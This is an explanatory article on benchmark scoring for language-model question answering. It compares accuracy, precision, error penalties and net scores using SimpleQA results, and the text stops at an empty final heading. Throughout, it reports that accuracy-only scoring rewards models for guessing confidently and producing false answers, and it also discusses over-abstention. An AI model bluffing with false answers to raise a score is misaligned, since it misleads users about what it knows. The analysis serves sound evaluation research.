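# Precision versus completeness in question answering: how evaluation metrics reward or penalise a willingness to answer

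## Three outcomes of a question and the basic rates

Developers use benchmarks to compare how well large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a rule for scoring a model's replies. The rule has to deal with a trade-off between precision, which is how often the model is right when it answers, and completeness, which is how much of the requested information it supplies. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure tends to be more precise, but it skips some questions it would have got right. If it always answers, it is more complete but usually states more falsehoods. Scoring rules weigh precision and completeness differently, so the same model can do well under one rule and badly under another.

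A hallucination is a plausible but false statement made with confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. The article sorts replies to a question with a single right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. An abstention is a reply that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for missing context.

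A test that marks replies only as right or not right treats errors and abstentions the same. They differ for the person asking, because a wrong answer can leave her with a false belief, while an abstention only sends her to look elsewhere. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but attach no numbers to the ranking. The disagreement is over what those numbers should be. No single penalty for a wrong answer, relative to the credit for a right one, suits every use, because an invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, as Kalai and colleagues remark, while an invented capacity limit for a lift could do a great deal.

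### SimpleQA and its three grades

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in October 2024, records all three outcomes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built its set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Hired annotators wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that does not change over time. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the team kept only the questions on which both annotators agreed.

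The annotators also had to make the questions hard. They looked at four replies to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one reply was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore far higher than a user would see on everyday questions. The figures below also come from models answering from memory, without web search.

A second language model does the grading. It sees the reply and the reference answer and assigns one of three grades:

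- Correct: the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- Not attempted: the reply does not give the whole reference answer, and does not contradict it either.

If the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect, because the false part counts even when it is hedged. Advice to search the web is graded not attempted. A reply to another question that names one of two daughters and admits to being unsure of the other is also graded not attempted, so this grade covers slightly more than strict abstention.

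Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. They also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found more problems with the set, including wrong reference answers and 119 near-identical questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut it down to 1,000 checked questions.

### The rates

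Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions, so that the total number of questions is N = C + W + A.

The answer rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of questions on which the model gives any answer, (C + W)/N. Accuracy is C/N, so an abstention lowers it as much as a mistake. The error rate is W/N. Precision is C/(C + W), the share of attempted questions that the model got right. Wei and colleagues call it "correct given attempted", and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) calls it "reliable accuracy".

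Completeness is how much of the requested information the model correctly supplies. When each question has a single short answer, the model supplies all of it or none, so completeness over the whole test is C/N, the same as accuracy. The two differ only when a question calls for several facts. For example, every sentence in a requested biography can be true even if the biography leaves out half of the important facts.

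Why not pick the best of these and report it alone? The three outcomes add up to 100%, so any two shares fix the remaining one, but a single share leaves the other two open. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 24%. It may have answered 24% of the questions and made no mistakes, or it may have answered all of them and been wrong on three out of four. Precision alone is no better, because it carries no trace of how many questions the model passed over: nine right answers out of ten attempts give 90%, whether the test had ten questions or four thousand. A short identity connects the two:

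accuracy = precision × answer rate

Two models can thus have the same accuracy even if one answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) shows the weakness of using precision alone on longer texts, where the most precise system was not the one that conveyed most of the important facts. *Know Your Limits* lists more than a dozen measures for systems that can abstain and concludes that none of them captures everything. OpenAI's stated goal for SimpleQA, in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), is to get as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible.

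Sources define "hallucination rate" with different denominators. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that family of models, uses the term on SimpleQA for the error rate, W/N. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, uses it on its AA-Omniscience test for wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct. When only the three outcomes are possible, this is W/(W + A), which measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one anyway.

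### Two real models and an imaginary one

The choice of rate matters a good deal for two models in the *GPT-5 System Card*: gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, and its predecessor, o4-mini. OpenAI later published all three outcomes for both in *Why language models hallucinate*. The table below also includes an imaginary third model that replies "I don't know" to everything.

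| Per 100 questions | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | C | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | W | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstained | A | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Answer rate | (C + W)/N | 48% | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy (here also completeness) | C/N | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Error rate | W/N | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Precision | C/(C + W) | 46% | 24% | undefined |

On accuracy o4-mini is ahead by two points. A leaderboard that printed only that column would list it as the slightly better model. Yet it gave a wrong answer to three questions in four, and gpt-5-thinking-mini to about one in four. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right nearly half the time, 22 out of 48, against 24 out of 99 for o4-mini. Over the whole of SimpleQA two points of accuracy come to roughly 87 questions, and the gap of 49 points in the error rate to about 2,120. So o4-mini produced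 something like 24 additional wrong answers for each additional right one. (OpenAI rounded the shares to whole percentages, and with a gap of only two points this ratio is rough.)

The hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, it is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the rates are 33% and 99%. o4-mini's rate is so high because it almost never abstained when it lacked the answer.

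The same pattern appeared in two further tests, with o4-mini ahead on accuracy and gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead on precision. Haas and colleagues tested both models on their cleaned set, listing gpt-5-thinking-mini as GPT-5 Mini, the name developers use to call it directly. It had an accuracy of 17.3% and a precision of 42.8%, against 23.0% and 23.8% for o4-mini. When Kalai and colleagues ran the original questions again, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. For o4-mini the shares were 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6%. The newer model's abstention rate varied by some ten points across the measurements, so the exact figure of 52% is best treated as approximate.

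Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have long overtaken them. They serve as the example because their counts are public and they differ so sharply in when they answer. Recent models still differ in this respect. The scores that Kalai and colleagues obtained in February 2026 imply that Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. Models do not always become less willing to answer from one generation to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 tends to answer more often when uncertain, with a hallucination rate of 50%.

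Sensible scoring rules can disagree about two models only when one has both more right answers and more wrong ones, as o4-mini does. In the same system card, by contrast, the full-sized gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, and the older o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong. Because gpt-5-thinking has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it does better on accuracy, error rate and precision, and no sensible scoring rule would rank o3 above it.

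The always-abstaining model is a test for scoring rules. It has the best possible error rate but is useless. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so evaluators must assign a value by convention. If it answered a single easy question correctly, its precision would be 100%. A rule that ranks such a model above a working one needs a justification, which may exist if wrong answers are harmful enough. Kalai and colleagues found that when a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, four leading models all scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had abstained on every question.

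### What a model knows and when it answers

The counts in the table depend on both the model's knowledge and its answering policy. Knowledge is the number of questions the model would answer correctly if it had to answer every one. The answering policy is how confident the model must be before it answers. Two models with the same knowledge can have very different counts if one abstains more readily, so a difference in accuracy may reflect either property.

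Kalai and colleagues separated the effects of knowledge and answering policy for the example pair by adding an instruction to every question that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. Abstentions fell to 1.5% for GPT-5-mini and 0.4% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini now answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, a small but statistically significant difference. o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy had therefore come from its policy on when to answer, and its knowledge was, if anything, slightly worse than GPT-5-mini's.

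The same figures can be used to estimate how well GPT-5-mini abstained. When instructed to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only 5.8 more right. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, compared with more than two in five of the answers it gave without that instruction. This estimate assumes that the model still got right every question it had answered correctly before, which is not guaranteed across two separate runs. Still, the gap is so wide that the model must have been fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

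Those 5.8 points are also a loss from over-abstention, which means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly. If A⁺ denotes these abstentions, the over-abstention rate is A⁺/(C + A⁺), the share of the model's potential right answers that it withheld. For GPT-5-mini, this is 5.8/21.8, or about 27%.

A cleaner way to measure A⁺ is to require a best guess after each abstention, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. The experimenters can then check, question by question, whether the model withheld a correct answer.

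Some papers define over-abstention more simply, as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition, and *Know Your Limits* gives an equivalent formula. It works for tests that mix answerable and impossible questions, where the main worry is a model that refuses both. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so gpt-5-thinking-mini's over-abstention rate there would equal its whole abstention rate of 52%, and saying "I don't know" instead of guessing wrong would count as a fault. Whether it is a fault depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and there are five main positions on that.

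Accuracy counts only correct answers, so errors and abstentions both score zero. Error penalties deduct points for wrong answers and leave abstentions at zero. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question so that the model can decide when to answer based on the stakes. Other metrics average precision and completeness into a single ratio, such as the F-score that Wei and colleagues report for SimpleQA. Confidence scoring has the model give a probability with every answer, even where it would have chosen to abstain, and measures how well those probabilities match the results.

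## Counting only correct answers

Most leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark score, use accuracy or a similar metric such as the pass rate, the share of tasks a model completes successfully. Accuracy has advantages over the alternatives, although critics say it encourages models to guess.

Evaluators who use accuracy don't have to agree on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. OpenAI's researchers concede that matching the penalty to the likely harm of each error would be impractical. Accuracy fixes the penalty at zero, so nobody can adjust it to favour a particular model.

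Counting only correct answers also simplifies grading, because the grader has to decide only whether a reply contains the right answer, not whether a hedged or partial reply counts as an abstention. For many tests, a short program can do this by comparing multiple-choice letters or running code. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe their 2,500 expert-level questions as suited to automated grading, each with an unambiguous and easily verified solution. This supports their choice of questions more than the scoring rule, since an error penalty also works better with checkable answers.

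Accuracy also compares all models on the same questions, whereas precision scores each model only on the questions it answers, so a model that skips the hard ones is scored on easier questions. A model can't do well on accuracy by declining to answer, but it can achieve a low hallucination rate that way. For example, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test, at 1%.

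The most important argument for counting only correct answers is that accuracy measures what a model knows, separately from how cautious it is. This holds only if every model answers every question, which is why o4-mini's lead over GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA disappeared once both were told to guess. Researchers who want to measure knowledge therefore often require an answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) required one when testing how useful its models were, and allowed abstention only when testing for hallucination. Multiple-choice tests without an "I don't know" option also force an answer.

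In some tasks, a wrong answer does little harm. A programmer who runs a good set of tests on every proposed fix will quickly find most of the bad ones, so a failed fix leaves her only slightly worse off than no fix. Accuracy is close to the right measure for her, but it is much less suitable for someone who cannot check the answer.

### Why abstaining never pays

The main objection to accuracy as a metric is that a model always scores at least as well by guessing as by abstaining, and nearly always better. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this in their Observation 1.

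The setting is a question with a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives every abstention 0 and every other reply either 0 or 1, with at least one reply getting 1. The test-taker knows this but may not know which reply is right, so it assigns a probability to each possibility. The claim is that, whatever those probabilities are, some other reply has a higher expected score than abstaining.

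The proof takes three steps:

1. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the expected score of a reply is simply the probability that it is correct. For an abstention this is 0.
2. Some reply is certain to be correct, even if the test-taker has no idea which one. The probabilities of all the replies must therefore add up to at least 1. (They can add up to more, because "1.5" and "3/2" may both be correct.)
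3. A finite list of numbers that adds up to at least 1 must contain a number above 0. The reply with that probability has a higher expected score than any abstention.

On a question with four options, A to D, and exactly one right answer, a model with no relevant knowledge gives each option a probability of 25%. Any guess then has an expected score of 0.25, against 0 for "I don't know". If the model can rule out A and B and gives C 55% and D 45%, answering C has an expected score of 0.55. The four probabilities always add up to 1, so the largest is never below 0.25. Over 100 such questions, a model with no relevant knowledge would gain about 25 points by guessing.

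The gain is smaller when there are more possible answers. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so 10,000 guesses would earn about 27 points and produce about 9,973 false birthdays. That still scores higher on accuracy than abstaining 10,000 times. The rule also favours a specific guess over an honest but vague answer, since "30 September" may score a point while "sometime in autumn" scores nothing even if it is true.

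Observation 1 shows which reply is best, but not by how much. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gained only about six points from guessing. But models on leaderboards are often only a point or two apart, so a gain of that size can change their ranking.

The result also depends on assumptions about the questions and the grading. Some tests include questions whose official answer is that nobody can tell, so "I don't know" earns full credit. One in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb. If a question has no correct answer and the grader gives every reply 0, guessing and abstaining tie. Grading errors can favour guessing, because a wrong answer may earn a point. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

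In an earlier version of the argument, OpenAI's researchers call the proof trivial. They illustrate it with two models with the same knowledge. Model A signals when its answer is uncertain and never hallucinates, while Model B is similar but always guesses when uncertain. Model B scores higher on accuracy, although most people would rather rely on Model A.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

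How much Observation 1 matters in practice depends on how many influential tests use binary grading. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, which together contain ten different evaluations. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine tests written by other teams, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a test of their own. For HELM, the researchers used the Capabilities leaderboard, which Stanford lists first.

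| Evaluation | Task | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR | Academic questions and multi-step reasoning | The right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
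| IFEval | Writing text to detailed instructions | Following the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | A fix that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | Replying to real user chats | A rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its results, but its primary metric is accuracy.

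WildBench is the only exception, and its partial credit may not help a model that abstains. Another language model rates each reply using a rubric. Poor replies that do not help the user solve the problem in any meaningful way get a 3 or 4, while fair replies with some issues, such as factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information, get a 5 or 6. "I don't know" does not solve the user's problem, so it would probably get a 3 or 4, below a helpful-looking reply that contains an invented fact. If so, WildBench encourages bluffing even more than accuracy does, because a flawed reply could beat an abstention, whereas under accuracy a reply that is sure to be wrong only ties with one. The rubric also puts invented facts and missing information in the same band, which gives a model little reason to leave out a detail it doubts. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, as Kalai and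 colleagues do not report how WildBench's grader rated abstentions.

Ten evaluations are a small sample, and HELM as a whole includes hundreds, some of which give credit for "I don't know". But developers focus most on the few in headline rankings. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The HELM team chose tests for its main leaderboard by how recent, clear, widely adopted and reproducible they were and whether top models had already mastered them, but did not consider how they treated uncertainty.

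Two of the four leaderboards are no longer active. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and Stanford CRFM put HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. A current equivalent is the Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate). Four other evaluations, including a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, have a combined weight of 45%. They count only the share of attempts that succeed, so a model that declines a task scores the same as one that fails it.

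The 5% weight for non-hallucination can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini had the same counts on AA-Omniscience as on SimpleQA. Out of the 15 available points, gpt-5-thinking-mini would get 2.2 for accuracy and 3.3 for non-hallucination, or 5.5 in total. o4-mini would get 2.4 and 0.1, or 2.5. But a model that always abstained would get the full 5 points for non-hallucination and also score well above o4-mini, which is the kind of result that defenders of accuracy warn about. Artificial Analysis has since shifted the balance towards accuracy. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index gave accuracy and hallucination 6.25% each, and by version 4.3 the weights were 10% and 5%.

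### Will better models or extra benchmarks solve the problem?

Web search and larger models can limit wrong answers by raising accuracy, since a model that gets 97% of its questions right can be wrong on at most 3%. But Kalai and colleagues argue that some answers will always be unavailable to a model, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it, and that scoring by accuracy still rewards guessing when the model is uncertain.

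Benchmarks also tend to get harder, because once models master a test it stops distinguishing between them and evaluators replace it. Humanity's Last Exam was created because top models had come close to perfect scores on many older tests, and when Kalai and colleagues wrote, every reported score on it was below 30%. Rankings therefore usually depend on tests that models still often get wrong, which leaves plenty of room for guessing. More accurate models are not necessarily more restrained, either. In the version 4.0 results that VentureBeat reported, Google's two models had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 54% and 51%. When they did not have the right answer, they gave a wrong one 88% and 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an accuracy of 43%.

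Another suggestion is to keep accuracy as it is and publish separate tests for hallucination. Accuracy would remain a measure of knowledge alone, and readers could weigh the two scores themselves. Kalai and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a developer who makes a model more cautious may raise its score on one hallucination test but lower its scores on many accuracy tests. In their experiment, they used a simple method to make four leading models abstain when two of their own answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered each model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted.

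Recording abstentions in a benchmark may not change what people report. SimpleQA grades unattempted questions separately, yet developers often publish only its accuracy, which Kalai and colleagues say goes against its creators' intentions. The Intelligence Index, a headline ranking, does include a hallucination measure, AA-Omniscience. Including it changed the main score, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend than adding a separate test would be.

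### Does accuracy cause models to guess?

Accuracy provably rewards guessing, but whether it makes deployed models guess is an empirical question. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), student notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, makes the stronger claim that hallucinations often persist after training simply because evaluators grade models on correctness. This is true only if developers choose or train their models with accuracy in mind and the resulting guessing carries over from tests to ordinary use.

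Kalai and colleagues write that scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. This is plausible, given how prominently companies publish their results, but the researchers do not measure it. Their survey of ten evaluations shows that the incentive is widespread but not how developers respond to it.

False answers also have other causes. The same paper argues that models learn to produce falsehoods in pretraining, when they learn to predict text and before anyone scores their answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Benchmarks cannot explain these errors, although they may explain why later training fails to remove them. Developers also respond differently to the same leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often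 on SimpleQA than Gemini 3 Pro, so accuracy rankings cannot by themselves determine how often a model guesses.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers so that it produces more of them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes the standard reward for short factual questions as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or an expression of uncertainty, which is accuracy applied one question at a time. Models in that paper and in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave fewer wrong answers when researchers gave them credit for abstaining. Accuracy can therefore shape behaviour when developers use it as a training reward, but these experiments do not test whether public leaderboards lead developers to use it.

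## Subtracting points for wrong answers

Accuracy gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. With an error penalty, the evaluator gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. The score over a whole test is (C − L × W)/N, where C is the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and N the number of questions. Accuracy is the special case L = 0.

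Supporters of a penalty want the model that users would trust more to score higher. OpenAI describes penalising confident errors more heavily than uncertainty as a straightforward fix. Wei and colleagues add that researchers like to compare models by a single number, and that an error penalty provides one without a loophole, because the evaluator decides how sure a model must be before answering raises its expected score.

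### How sure a model must be

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If the model gives that answer, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

An abstention scores 0, so answering is better when this expression is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The table applies it to the earlier multiple-choice example, in which the model gave its best option a 55% chance of being right.

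| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 55% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.44 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.80 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.50 | Abstain |

High confidence thresholds require very large penalties. Deducting one point for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but raising the threshold to 99% requires deducting 99 points.

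An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores. Kalai and colleagues show that deducting L points for an error is equivalent to giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. With L = 3, a correct answer, an abstention and an error score 1, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which changes neither the ranking of models nor the best choice on any question.

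The derivation uses the true probability that an answer is right, but a model has only its own estimate. Suppose L = 3 and a model estimates this probability at 80% when it is really 60%. The model answers because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but the actual average is a loss of 0.6. Wei and colleagues asked models for confidence figures and found that the figures were consistently too high. A penalised score therefore depends on how accurately a model estimates its chance of being right, as well as on how many questions it can answer correctly.

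### Chow's rule for rejecting an input

The threshold is much older than language models. Engineers who built pattern-recognition systems, which sort inputs such as images of characters into classes, had to decide when a system should reject an input, meaning decline to classify it. Highleyman (1962) assigned one loss to a misrecognised input, a smaller loss to a rejected one and no loss to a correctly recognised one, and credited C. K. Chow with the general solution for minimising the expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule and how errors and rejections trade off under it.

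*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for a system that receives a penalty of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The system should reject an input if the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less, and otherwise choose that class. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system should answer only if that probability is above 80%.

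This is the same decision as answering under an error penalty, with losses in place of points. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L. Dividing by 1 + L rescales the losses to 0 for a correct answer, 1/(1 + L) for an abstention and 1 for a wrong answer. Chow's c is therefore 1/(1 + L), and his threshold of 1 − c is L/(1 + L), which equals t. For example, a c of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points.

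If a model withholds ten answers that are each 80% likely to be right, it gives up about eight correct answers and avoids about two errors. At L = 4, where the threshold is 80%, the eight points lost equal the eight points saved, so the model scores about the same whether or not it answers. When the answers are less likely to be right, withholding them saves more points than it loses. Chow also showed that the error rate of a system that follows the best rule can be calculated from how rejections change with the threshold. That calculation needs accurate probabilities, so it would understate the errors of an overconfident model.

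As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, Chow's rule requires a model to determine only whether its probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, mistaking 88% for 96% would not change the decision.

Researchers in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, use the same rule under the name effective reliability, which Whitehead and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model gets the usual accuracy credit for an answer that is at least partly right, 0 for an abstention and −c for an answer that earns no credit. Their c is a penalty like L, not Chow's rejection cost. The only real difference is the partial credit, which visual question answering allows because human annotators often describe the same image in different words.

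### Exams that deduct for wrong answers

OpenAI's researchers mention standardised tests as a precedent, since some have long used negative marking. The best-known version, called formula scoring, deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A candidate who guesses blindly is right one time in five, so the expected score is

1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0

Blind guessing thus neither helps nor hurts on average. For a question with k options, the deduction with this property is 1/(k − 1).

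Formula scoring was meant to estimate how much a candidate knows. Suppose someone knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses blindly on the other 40. She will get about 8 of those right and 32 wrong, for a raw total of 68. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer brings her score back to 60.

Even with this deduction, guessing scores at least as well on average as abstaining, because the most probable of five options always has a probability of at least 20%, which is the threshold for L = 0.25. Any partial knowledge makes a guess worthwhile. A candidate who can rule out one option gains 0.06 points on average by guessing among the rest, and one who can rule out three gains 0.38. An examiner would need a larger deduction to reward leaving a question blank.

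Candidates do not always follow this arithmetic. In an experiment that the economist Katherine Baldiga published in 2014, volunteers answered practice questions from SAT subject tests. Without a penalty, they all answered every question. When she presented the test as an SAT and added a small penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although the two groups knew the material equally well. Volunteers who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge, so the penalty made scores depend partly on willingness to take risks.

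The SAT, an American university admissions test, used the quarter-point deduction until 2016. When the College Board, which runs the test, removed the deduction, it said that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

The available figures suggest that GPT-5-mini does not lose points through excessive caution, although a language model could in principle. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it got 5.8 more questions right per hundred and 55.9 more wrong. Guessing would therefore raise its score only if the penalty L were below 5.8/55.9, or about 0.10. Even the exam's quarter-point deduction would have lowered its score by about 8 points per hundred questions. SimpleQA questions are not multiple-choice, so a guess usually has far less than a one-in-five chance of being right, and a small penalty is enough to discourage guessing.

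### The example pair under a penalty

The next table re-scores gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI's published counts, in points per 100 questions. The always-abstaining model scores 0 at every penalty.

| Penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right, 26 wrong) | o4-mini (24 right, 75 wrong) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | o4-mini |
| 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.3 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
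| 1 | −4 | −51 | Always abstains |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | Always abstains |
| 9 | −212 | −651 | Always abstains |

o4-mini leads only under accuracy. The penalty at which the two models tie solves 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. That corresponds to a confidence threshold of 4%. Anyone who thinks a model should be more than 4% sure before it answers should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini on these counts.

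The break-even point is uncertain because o4-mini's two-point lead comes from rounded figures. The later run by Kalai and colleagues gives about 0.08, and Haas and colleagues' scores on their cleaned question set imply about 0.11. All three estimates are well below the quarter-point deduction on the old SAT, so choosing between these two models does not require an exact penalty for errors.

### When abstaining on everything wins

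At L = 1, both real models score worse than a program that always replies "I don't know", which scores 0. A model scores above 0 only if its precision is higher than the threshold. gpt-5-thinking-mini's precision on SimpleQA is 46%, so its score falls below 0 once L passes 0.85. o4-mini's score falls below 0 once L passes 0.32. Wei and colleagues point out that a penalty of 9 requires a precision of 90%, which none of the models they tested in 2024 reached.

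Sometimes this verdict is right. A clerk might copy a model's answers into official records without checking them, where each wrong entry does as much harm as a correct one does good. If her questions are as hard as SimpleQA's and leaving a field blank does no harm, she is better off using neither model. The same is true when errors do far more harm than correct answers do good.

Kalai and colleagues treat scores below 0 as a sign of overconfidence. A model that is told the penalty and accurately estimates its chance of being right can expect to score at least 0, because it can always abstain. The four leading models that scored below 0 at a penalty of 3 also did so at 9, even though the researchers had stated the scoring rule in each question. A negative score is weaker evidence of overconfidence for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, because OpenAI's published counts come from a test that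 did not announce a penalty.

The verdict is a defect when abstentions have a cost of their own. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples: a diagnostic system that declines to decide may send the patient for more tests, and a telephone system may have to pass the caller to a member of staff. These costs are often acceptable, but they are not zero. If an abstention costs a points, answering pays when

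p > (L − a)/(1 + L)

With L = 1 and a = 0.25, the threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%. The always-abstaining model now scores −25 per 100 questions, below gpt-5-thinking-mini's −17 but above o4-mini's −51. A penalty of about 0.08 per abstention, a twelfth of the value of a correct answer, is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of the always-abstaining model.

A score of −4 on SimpleQA can also mislead readers who apply it to everyday questions, on which precision should be higher because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. The score is evidence about how well the model answers hard factual questions from memory, and it does not show that the model is useless for everything else.

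### Net score

The simplest penalty in current use is L = 1, which makes the net score the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used this score in an evaluation in 2026, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as their source for it. Artificial Analysis uses the same weights in its AA-Omniscience Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports accuracy and error rate separately. Subtracting the error rate from accuracy gives 15 points per 100 questions for the full-sized gpt-5-thinking and 8 for o3.

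In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues calculated net scores for four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tested the consistency check mentioned earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The models were not given the scoring rule in these runs.

| Points per 100 questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
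| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised net score for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, while one who looked at net score would adopt it. This is good evidence that a penalty can change which techniques look worthwhile, although the experiment did not test how real developers would respond.

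The penalty also changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy by 12 points but came second on net score, because it abstained on about a third of the questions. Its lead over GPT-5 was only two points, and the researchers say they did not design the experiment as a controlled comparison between models. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both measures despite almost never abstaining, so a model can still win under a penalty by knowing more of the answers.

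Like accuracy, net score is incomplete on its own. A model can get a net score of 0 by abstaining on every question or by answering them all and getting half wrong. A system card therefore also needs to report at least one of the underlying rates.

### What a wrong answer costs

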